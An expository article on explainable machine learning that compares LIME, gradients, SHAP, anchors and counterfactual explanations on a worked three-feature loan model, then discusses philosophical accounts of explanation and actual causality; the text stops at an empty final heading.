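# Whether Machine Learning Has a Single Ideal Explanation Method, and the Case for Combining Several

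## The main kinds of explanation, shown on one example

Explainable machine learning is the field of computer science that develops ways to show people why a machine learning model produced a given output. A machine learning model is a function, fitted by a computer to past cases, that takes facts about a new case and returns a number. Banks use these models to assess loan applications, employers to assess job applicants, and hospitals to assess arriving patients. Few of these models are readable. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student. Even that network has 941 adjustable weights, and the leading networks of the same year had more than ten million.

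The demand for explanations is partly legal. A US lender that refuses credit has to tell the applicant the principal reason, according to *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018). *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that many companies comply by listing the facts that score highest under SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for scoring importance. SHAP and LIME are two of many explainers, a term for any method that produces an explanation of a model's output. Different explainers return different kinds of explanation. Some give every fact about the case a number, while others return an if-then rule or a slightly different applicant who would have got a different answer. Researchers disagree about whether any one explainer could serve every purpose.

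### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A feature is one item of the input a model receives, such as an applicant's income. The model turns the features into a score, which is its prediction. The bank sets a threshold, or cut-off, and makes its decision by comparing the score with that threshold. The prediction and the decision are easy to confuse, but an explanation of one can look quite different from an explanation of the other.

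Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a rule with three yes-or-no features to compare kinds of explanation. It reads naturally as a loan model. Let a record whether the applicant has a regular income, b whether they have savings, and c whether they have repaid an earlier loan, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

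$$\text{score} = 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c, \qquad \text{approve if score} \geq 0.5.$$

The applicant of interest has a = b = c = 1, so the score is 0.6 and the bank approves. Only eight different applicants are possible:

| a | b | c | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | refuse |
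| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

A post hoc local explanation explains a single output ("local") and is produced after the model has finished training ("post hoc"). Nobody needs one for this model, since a simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The model's simplicity makes it a good test case, because a reader can see all of it and check each explainer's output against it. The main explainers date from 2016 to 2019, and their definitions are still useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) still analyses gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals.

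### Scores for each feature: LIME and gradients

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, get the numbers by experiment. Their method, LIME, needs an input and a model it can query, and nothing from inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching random features off, which for a text means removing words and for a photograph means greying out patches. It runs the model on every copy and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Then it fits a linear model, a plain weighted sum, to the results:

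$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy, z′ lists which features are present in that copy, and π is the closeness weight. G is the set of linear models to choose from, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The weights in the chosen g are the explanation. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, LIME might give positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative weight to the absence of fatigue.

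For the loan score, LIME (with no limit on the number of features) returns weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, because the score is already a weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow f to be a yes-or-no output, and for the loan decision LIME's weights depend on which rows count as close. If LIME weights all eight rows of the table equally, the fitted weight of a feature is the approval rate with the feature on minus the rate with it off. That is 3/4 − 0 = 0.75 for a, and 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25 for b and c. If the closeness weight instead falls off so steeply that only the applicant and the three rows one change away matter, the weights approach 1, 0 and 0, because switching off a leads to a refusal, while switching off b alone or c alone doesn't change the decision. The user sets the width of the neighbourhood, and the loan problem provides no basis for choosing it.

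Gradient methods use calculus instead of an experiment. The gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature, calculated at the applicant's feature values. Software that trains neural networks already computes slopes, so the method needs almost no extra computation. For the loan score, the slopes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives the same figures here because every value is 1. The method fails for the decision, which is a step function, flat everywhere except at the threshold. The slopes at the applicant's values are therefore all 0, and a regular income appears to have no bearing on the approval.

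The trouble is not confined to yes-or-no outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is plainly the reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures from a baseline: a reference input, or set of inputs, against which an attribution method measures contributions. For a photograph the baseline might be an all-black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes on the way:

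$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to the change in output between baseline and input. With an all-zero baseline, the loan score's slope is constant along the path, so a gets (1 − 0) × 0.4 = 0.4 and the other two get 0.1 each, for a total of 0.6. The formula applies only to continuous functions, so it does not cover a sudden jump like the loan decision.

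### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP also starts from a baseline, but it gets from there to the applicant by switching features on one at a time. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee made it into a standard tool for explaining models. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have their baseline values. With F as the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature i is

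$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the Shapley value is feature i's average contribution over all possible orders.

We first explain the score, using an all-zero baseline. Adding a always raises the score by 0.4, regardless of which others are already present, and adding b or c always raises it by 0.1. The average contributions are therefore 0.4 for a and 0.1 each for b and c.

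For the decision, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Three features can arrive in six orders, and in each order exactly one arrival turns the refusal into an approval. In the order a, b, c, it is b, because a alone scores only 0.4 and a with b reaches 0.5. In the order a, c, b, it is c. In the other four orders, a arrives after at least one of the others and turns the refusal into an approval. So a gets 4/6 = 2/3, and b and c get 1/6 each. The formula gives the same value for a: the empty set contributes 0, the sets {b} and {c} contribute 1/6 × 1 each, and {b, c} contributes 1/3 × 1, for a total of 2/3.

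These figures are in the ratio 4:1:1, the same as those for the score, but the match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen and doesn't mean that prediction and decision have the same explanation. If the model's weights were 0.3, 0.22 and 0.22, all eight decisions in the table would stay the same, so the Shapley values of the decision would still be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Those of the score would become 0.3, 0.22 and 0.22. Income would then matter four times as much as savings for the decision, but less than one and a half times as much for the score.

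The contributions also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for the version with a single reference input, as in the loan calculation. Many other versions measure from the model's average output over a population. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for the average because a single reference input can be arbitrary. If half of all applicants have a regular income, half have savings and half have repaid a loan, then the contribution of a to the score is its weight times its distance from the average, 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and b and c get 0.05 each. All three contributions are half what they were with the single reference input, although the applicant and the model are the same.

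Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features. Three features have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so SHAP software usually works from a sample. One of its shortcuts uses LIME's regression, which Lundberg and Lee proved returns Shapley values under one particular choice of closeness weights. In the loan case, those weights force an exact fit on the first and last rows of the table and count the six rows between them equally. The regression then gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three results, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), come from fitting a weighted sum to the same eight decisions, and they differ only because the rows are weighted differently.

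SHAP and integrated gradients can give different results even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 and 0. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients credits it with the whole output. The Shapley calculation changes the numbers from 0 to their input values one at a time. The output rises only when the second change is made, so averaging over both orders gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right and is a notable concession, since they invented integrated gradients.

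### Rules: anchors

A reader cannot tell from a list of weights which other cases it applies to. LIME's inventors raised this problem two years after introducing the method, in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). They looked at a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable. LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

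An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies and that nearly always gives the same output, whatever values the other features take. Finding one requires the input, a model to query and a source of altered inputs. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same output as the original, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 0.95. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it, and among rules that are precise enough, the one with the highest coverage is best. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts with an empty rule, repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision, and stops once the rule meets the precision threshold with high statistical confidence.

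With all eight applicants in the loan table equally likely, the condition a = 1 has a precision of 3/4, since the bank approves three of the four applicants with a regular income. The conditions b = 1 and c = 1 each have a precision of 2/4. The algorithm keeps a = 1 and, because 3/4 is below 0.95, adds a second condition. Both "a = 1 and b = 1" and "a = 1 and c = 1" have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. The output is therefore either "if the applicant has a regular income and savings, approve" or the same rule with a repaid loan in place of savings. The two rules are equally good, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

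Real anchors can be just as short. For a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". In a middle range of credit scores, the anchor also had to include the loan size.

### Changed cases: counterfactual explanations

Anchors describe what would keep the output the same, while a counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that gets a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is told that the bank refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The lender can provide this explanation without disclosing anything about the model's internal workings.

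To find one, an algorithm holds the model fixed and adjusts the input. Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is the gap between the model's output for the changed input x′ and the output y′ that the user wants. The second is the distance between the changed input and the original. In practice, the algorithm raises λ step by step until the first term is close enough to zero, so it finds an input that gives the new outcome and is still close to the original.

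"Near" needs a definition, and much depends on it. The one that Wachter and colleagues recommend adds up the changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation, or MAD):

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

They tried several distance measures on the law students' data, looking for the smallest change that would bring each predicted grade to the average. One student had a college grade average of 3.7, an entrance exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. Under ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had an impossible grade average of −1.6. Under the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score dropped to 32.4. For two black students with below-average predictions, the counterfactuals changed race to white as well as raising the exam score. The change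 of race is direct evidence that the network was using race.

In the loan example the applicant already has the approval, so a counterfactual shows what would have lost it. Switching off a (regular income) leaves 0.2, a refusal. Switching off only b or only c leaves 0.5, still an approval, but switching off both leaves 0.4, a refusal. Any other set that reverses the decision contains a, so the minimal sets are {a} and {b, c}. If each change adds one unit of distance, {a} is at distance one and {b, c} at distance two, so the method returns "without a regular income, the bank would have refused". If a change in income added more than twice as much distance as a change in either of the other features, the method would return {b, c} instead.

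One counterfactual can thus hide another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, respond with DiCE, a method that looks for k counterfactuals at once and rewards them for being unlike each other:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)}.$$

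The first two terms apply the earlier method to a group of counterfactuals, except that DiCE's version of yloss stops penalising a counterfactual once its score is safely past the threshold, because demanding the highest possible score would force needlessly large changes. The new part is the determinant of K, a table of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

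For yes-or-no features, DiCE's distance is the share of features that differ. Suppose it has to choose between two pairs of refused applicants. The first pair is (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the two smallest changes. The second is (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), where (0, 0, 1) loses savings as well as income. Both pairs lie at an average distance of 1/2 from the applicant. The members of the first pair differ in all three features, so K₁₂ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and the determinant is 3/4. The members of the second differ in one feature, so K₁₂ = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and the determinant is 7/16. We can ignore yloss here because the bank refuses all of these applicants. DiCE therefore takes the first pair, which has the larger determinant, and reports both {a} and {b, c}. Users can also forbid changes to particular features or limit their range. New work still refers to DiCE, and *Diversified and Perceptible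 Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) restates its definition unchanged.

Applicants the bank has turned down need such options most. Ustun and colleagues brought the idea of algorithmic recourse into machine learning, meaning a person's ability to get a better decision by changing features they control. An applicant with a regular income but no savings and no repaid loan scores 0.4, and has recourse if they can start saving.

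The approved applicant might wonder how much their savings mattered. The Shapley value of savings is 0.1 for the score and 1/6 for the decision. LIME gives 0.25 or close to 0, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Savings appear in one anchor but not in another that is equally good. The nearest counterfactual leaves savings unchanged, and the next nearest removes them. All of these outputs are computed correctly from the same one-line model, which raises the question of whether one of them is the right explanation.

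## The questions that different methods answer

The usual defence of the seemingly conflicting outputs for the approved loan applicant is that they answer different questions. A Shapley value measures how far a feature moved the model's output, while a counterfactual lists changes that would have reversed the decision, so the two can differ without either being wrong. If this defence holds, the best method depends on what someone wants to know.

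### Four questions about one loan

Feature attribution answers the question "How much did each feature move the score?" For the approved applicant, measured from an all-zero baseline, a regular income (a) added 0.4, and savings (b) and a repaid loan (c) added 0.1 each. People easily misread such a list as a ranking of what to change. Suppose the bank refuses another applicant, who has savings and a repaid loan but no regular income and scores 0.2. Against the same baseline, savings and the repaid loan again get 0.1 each. Income gets 0 because its value is the same as the baseline's, even though a regular income is the only change that would get this applicant the loan.

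A counterfactual explanation answers the question "Which changes would reverse the decision?" It describes the model, but people commonly mistake it for a description of the world. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) imagines a patient whom a model places at high risk of stroke, and whose prediction would change if their body-mass index were 27 instead of 33. Lowering the patient's index might not lower their actual risk, because the model has learned only which facts tend to occur together. The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. As Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) point out in *From What Ifs to Insights*, it means the changed input in explainable machine learning, but in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, it usually means the outcome a person would have had under a different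 treatment. One of their examples is a job applicant whose prediction would switch from rejection to interview if their CV had included Python and AI, though adding those words would not make the applicant a better programmer.

Anchors answer the question "Which values guarantee the decision?" The rule "if the applicant has a regular income and savings, approve" gives conditions that are enough for approval, but a hasty reader will think they are required. The bank also approves an applicant with a regular income and a repaid loan but no savings, who scores 0.5. An applicant who misread the rule would expect a refusal in that case.

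None of these methods covers the question "What does the model do in general?" A partial dependence plot does. It is a graph of the model's average output as one feature varies:

$$\text{PDP}_p(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f\big(x^{(i)}_{-p},\, z\big).$$

The formula takes k cases, sets feature p to the value z in all of them, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the outputs. Over the eight possible loan applicants, the approval rate is 1/4 with savings switched off and 1/2 with savings switched on. This difference of 25 percentage points is an average, not the effect of savings on any given person's chances. Savings decide the outcome for applicants with a regular income and no repaid loan, and make no difference for the other three combinations of income and repayment history.

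LIME also gave savings a weight of 0.25 when it counted all eight applicants equally. So with a wide enough neighbourhood, LIME summarises the whole model instead of explaining one decision, and a user who doesn't check the width setting may not know whether the weights describe one applicant or all of them.

### "Why this rather than that?"

Philosophers of science tied explanations to questions long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is incomplete until its contrast is clear. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* retells one of his examples, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The questioner may want to know, for example, why Adam ate the apple rather than threw it away. The question also carries what van Fraassen called a relevance relation, which determines the kind of information that would count as an answer.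 Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know what caused it or, in a power station, what the shape is for. On this view, an explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to computer scientists along with a large body of psychology. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect a selection of causes rather than the complete list, and adapt their explanations to what the listener already believes. Contrasts can also make explaining easier. Miller and colleagues (2017) note in *Explainable AI* that answering "why P rather than Q?" requires only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of P. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*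 (2026) applies the idea to a vehicle that took road A. The implied question is why it did not take another route, and the answer may be that the other route was slower.

The idea also explains a puzzle in the loan figures, because a baseline is a kind of contrast. With the all-zero baseline, SHAP explains why the approved applicant scores 0.6 rather than 0. With the average applicant as the baseline, it explains why they score 0.6 rather than 0.3, and each contribution halves because the gap has halved. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, find that even a small technical step can change a method's assumptions about what an explanation is. For example, a plain gradient treats an input as explainable on its own, while integrated gradients explains it only relative to a reference point.

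Several writers have concluded that machine learning cannot have one ideal kind of explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) drops the assumption that each event has a single correct explanation, and infers that no one answer from an automated system is sure to explain the event to everybody. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) works from van Fraassen's theory and adds the requirement that an algorithm be able to produce the explanation in practice, which philosophers never had to meet. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) prefers Peter Achinstein's theory, in which explaining is an attempt to make a particular person understand. Depending on the listener, that may require describing logical relationships or causes. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews the philosophical accounts and also holds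 that different types of explanation suit different goals.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also sees no reason to expect one interpretative strategy to work equally well in all cases, because users differ in background and purpose. But he dismisses van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories in a footnote as lacking objectivity. He proposes aiming for understanding, which a simplified and partly false model can provide, as idealised models do in physics.

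The best-known objection to van Fraassen's theory, from Kitcher and Salmon (1987), is that it places no real limits on the relevance relation. If someone defined a relation of "astral influence", his theory would imply that the position of the planets explains the hour of a person's death. A defender can reply that current science rules such relations out. Kitcher and Salmon thought this reply created a problem for van Fraassen, because any limits strong enough to exclude astrology would bring back the objective standard of explanation he wanted to do without. Freiesleben makes a related objection about machine learning, arguing that who is asking helps to pick out good explanations but does not affect what counts as an explanation.

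The case for several methods can survive these objections, because it needs only the weaker claim that different audiences want different things explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim is compatible with traditional theories of explanation. There would be a conflict only if the correctness of an answer still depended on the audience after the question had been fully specified. The loan example doesn't require such dependence, because once someone has fixed the output, the baseline and the distance measure, anyone can check the resulting figures against the eight rows of the table.

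### Explaining a prediction and explaining a decision

A loan applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know why it refused the application rather than approving it, but SHAP in its usual form explains the model's score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining a score and explaining a decision are separate tasks, and that people who use feature weights to explain a decision will often go wrong. A decision can depend on more than any single prediction. A bank may lend to somebody who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough to cover the risk, and a charity may base its decision on one model's estimate of the chance of a gift multiplied by another model's estimate of its size.

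They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that meets two conditions. Replacing the values of those features changes the decision, and replacing the values of only some of them does not. Let C be the decision system, c its decision about the case I, and I′(E) the same case after the features in the set E have taken on replacement values, such as the population average. Then E is an explanation if and only if

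$$C(I'(E)) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad C(I'(E')) = c \;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E.$$

For the approved loan applicant, with zeros as the replacement values, the minimal sets are again {a} and {b, c}. Wachter and colleagues use a different definition, under which they look for the smallest sufficient change. This definition fixes the replacement values in advance, so the explanation identifies the features but not the smallest change in them that would alter the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant who asked for too large a loan may prefer to know the largest amount they could have borrowed.

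One test of the weights uses a case with three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a system that decides "yes" if the score is at least 1. The first scoring rule is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, which gives 22. A₃ has no influence on the decision, because it adds to the score only if A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. Yet the Shapley values of the score are 6, 6 and 10, which makes A₃ appear to matter most.

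Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead fixes the problem for this rule, giving A₃ a weight of 0. But it gives the same weights for two other rules that behave quite differently.

| Score | Shapley values of the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
| A₁A₂ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁} and {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} and {A₃} |

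Under the top rule, the decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ are removed. Under the middle rule, removing either one changes it. The bottom rule is the most awkward for SHAP, because removing A₃ reverses the decision even though its weight is zero. Adding A₃ after both other features turns a "no" into a "yes", and adding it after just one of them turns a "yes" into a "no". These effects cancel out over the six possible orders.

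Counterfactual explanations also lose information, as a fourth rule shows. Let the score be A₁A₂A₃, so that a "yes" requires all three features. The counterfactual explanations are {A₁}, {A₂} and {A₃}, the same as for the bottom rule in the table. But the bottom rule gives a "yes" to a case that has only A₁, while the fourth rule gives it a "no". This time the Shapley values differ, since the fourth rule gives each feature 1/3.

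#### Three case studies

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then look for the same problems in real data. They train a logistic regression, a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability, on 71,938 Lending Club loans and simulate a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 23%. For each of four refused applicants, SHAP (calculated for the decision) ranks the loan amount first. The counterfactual explanations vary much more between applicants. One applicant has six, including the loan amount alone, which is $16,122 above average, and the combination of below-average income and a below-average credit history. Another applicant has fifteen, and the only explanation the two share is the loan amount.

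They next allow only loan amount and income to vary for that second applicant. SHAP gives each a weight of 0.5, and correcting either one reverses the refusal. They then make the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, so the applicant would have to correct both, but the weights stay at 0.5 each. From the weights alone, the applicant could not tell whether to ask for less money, show more income or do both.

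The same study also shows a weakness in counterfactual explanations of this kind. Like SHAP, they depend on a reference point. When the replacement values come from the average borrower, the loan amount is a reason for refusal. When they are typical of similar applicants whom the lender would approve, the loan amount is no longer a reason for any of the four people, because those applicants ask for similar sums. For the applicant with six explanations, income becomes the only reason, and the shortfall grows from $9,065 to $32,568. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest using average values in explanations for a manager and values from similar approved applicants in explanations for the person who wants the loan.

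Their next study has 10,822 features, one for each Facebook page a user could have Liked. A fictitious firm uses a model to predict which users are over 50 and advertises to the 1% with the highest probabilities, including a 34-year-old with 64 Likes. In five runs of SHAP for this user, only Paul McCartney's page was in the top three every time. Taking eight times as many samples made the ranking stable. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found several pages, including McCartney's and Elvis Presley's, where removing that one Like would have kept the user from seeing the advertisement. This is a good practical argument against estimating Shapley values by sampling, but not against Shapley values themselves, which are the same on every run when it is feasible to calculate them exactly.

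The last study uses data from a US veterans' charity deciding which households to write to. One model predicts whether a household will give, another predicts how much, and the system multiplies the two predictions. The two models share only one of their top five features by SHAP value. The average size of past gifts has a negative SHAP value in the model of the amount, yet it appears in all six counterfactual explanations of why the charity should write to one household. Part of this difference comes from comparing weights for the separate models with explanations of the combined decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that SHAP can also explain the combined decision, although the weights would then have the defects in the table.

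These studies date from 2020 and used simulated decisions and fairly simple models, and no applicant or donor saw the explanations. Those limits don't affect the small examples, which are arithmetic. Shmueli and colleagues still made the same distinction in 2025, writing that LIME and SHAP explain a numerical score and do not supply a counterfactual. The evidence supports preferring counterfactuals for one task, explaining decisions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that any one explanation will be best for every objective.

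### Who asks what

If the best method depends on the question, it helps to know who tends to ask which. Freiesleben considers a model that predicts strokes. A physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features it relied on. A health insurer wants to be sure that customers can't game the model. A scientist hopes to discover unknown risk factors, and a patient wants to know how to lower their risk. The physician and the insurer are asking about the model, but the scientist and the patient are asking about strokes, so an explanation of the model answers their questions only if the model has captured the right facts about the disease.

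In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the people around an AI system into four groups by what they know and want, and match each group with methods. They place their work alongside earlier user-centred research such as that of Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020).

| Group | Knowledge of the domain | Technical knowledge | Goal | Suggested explainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
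| Developers (researchers, engineers) | low | high | debug and improve the model | gradient methods, LIME, SHAP |
| Operators (doctors, bankers) | high | low | support their own decisions | counterfactuals |
| Validators (auditors, compliance officers) | medium | medium | check fairness, robustness and legal compliance | gradient methods, LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals |
| Subjects (patients, customers) | low | low | understand or contest a decision | counterfactuals |

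The full list also includes techniques for studying a network's internal parts, which Dhar and colleagues recommend mainly to developers. They warn that the groups overlap, since a developer may also audit. The bottom row fits poorly with current practice. Cheon and colleagues reported that many companies give refused customers the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, but the list assigns those methods to engineers and auditors.

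Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, starts from the questions and lists five kinds: why, why not, what if, how to, and what the overall pattern is. The framework records which evidence each method uses and how that evidence reaches the person who asked. Zhong adds that describing a method this way does not establish that its explanation is faithful to the model or that anyone has understood it. The same caution applies to the table above. Dhar and colleagues derive their matches from the methods' properties and each group's needs, and their worked example is imagined. The matches are sensible guidance, but they aren't evidence that bankers or patients do better with the method in their row.

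### Does every method answer a question worth asking?

People with different questions need different answers. It does not follow that each existing method answers some useful question, or answers it well.

It is unclear what question the Shapley value of a decision answers. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ask why an average over feature orderings should be relevant to explaining a decision. In the loan example, the 2/3 for a regular income is the share of imaginary orderings in which adding that feature changes the decision, but a real applicant's features are all present at once. An engineer who wants a rough ranking of features before looking for bugs may be satisfied with this figure, but it is hard to think of a question an applicant would ask that it would answer.

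The defence that different methods address different questions also fails when two methods disagree about the same question. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both supposed to measure how much each input contributed to a model's output. Yet for a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, they divide the credit differently, even from the same baseline. Defining each method's question as whatever the method computes, such as "what is the Shapley value?", would mean that no method could ever be wrong. Researchers have measured how often explainers disagree on real models, and differences in the questions can explain only part of that disagreement.

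Even a method designed for a good question may give a bad answer. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that local approximations such as LIME's work more like scientific models than like everyday explanations, so users have to know where the approximation stops holding. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, extends the comparison with science and asks when a simplification is harmless. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles never interact, but this is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions hardly affect the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, and therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Like the gas law, an explainer should distort only what makes no difference to the output. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution methods and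 counterfactual methods can both fail this test. She also cites earlier work in which the best attribution method agreed with the underlying model only about 85% of the time, with LIME often lower.

The argument has a further gap, because the variety of questions cannot by itself rule out a single source of answers. Anyone who has the table of eight loan applicants can answer all four questions by reading off contributions, reversals, guarantees and averages. For large models, the obstacle is human capacity. Mattioli and colleagues point out that a complete specification of the model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no person could follow it. Any account short enough to follow has to leave something out, and much of the dispute about ideal explanations concerns which facts about the model it has to keep.

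## Necessity and sufficiency as a standard for an ideal explanation

An explanation short enough to follow should at least keep the facts that mattered, and two old tests can identify them. A fact is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever else is true. Mothilal and Tan, who devised the rule behind the loan example, use these tests to define an ideal explanation and then use that definition to compare attribution methods with counterfactual ones.

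### Actual causes and but-for causes

The definition is based on the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern set out in a 2016 book. Actual causality concerns single events, such as whether one man's smoking caused his cancer, while most causal research estimates general effects, such as how much smoking raises the risk of cancer.

The simplest way to test whether a single event caused an outcome is to check whether the outcome would have happened without it. This is called the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, retell a well-known case where the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Halpern's remedy is to repeat the test while holding some other facts fixed. If we hold fixed the fact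 that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

Mothilal and Tan treat a model's output as the event and the feature values as its possible causes. Under their definition, a set of feature values is an actual cause of the output if it passes three conditions:

1. The input has these values, and the model gives this output.
2. There is some setting of other features under which the output stays the same while the set keeps its values, and changes if the set takes some other values.
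3. No smaller part of the set passes the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is an actual cause that requires no change to the other features. For the approved loan applicant, a regular income (a) is a but-for cause, because losing it alone leads to a refusal. Savings (b) are an actual cause but not a but-for cause. If the repaid loan (c) is set to 0, the applicant scores 0.5 with savings and 0.4 without, so the decision then depends on b. The repaid loan is likewise an actual cause but not a but-for cause. All three features are therefore actual causes, so the actual-cause definition does not distinguish them, and Mothilal and Tan mostly use the but-for version from then on.

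Chockler and Halpern point out that this differs slightly from Halpern's definition, which allows other features to be held fixed only at their actual values. With c held at its actual value of 1, changing savings alone makes no difference, so the actual causes under Halpern's definition are {a} and {b, c}, the same two sets that a counterfactual search finds.

### The loan has two ideal explanations

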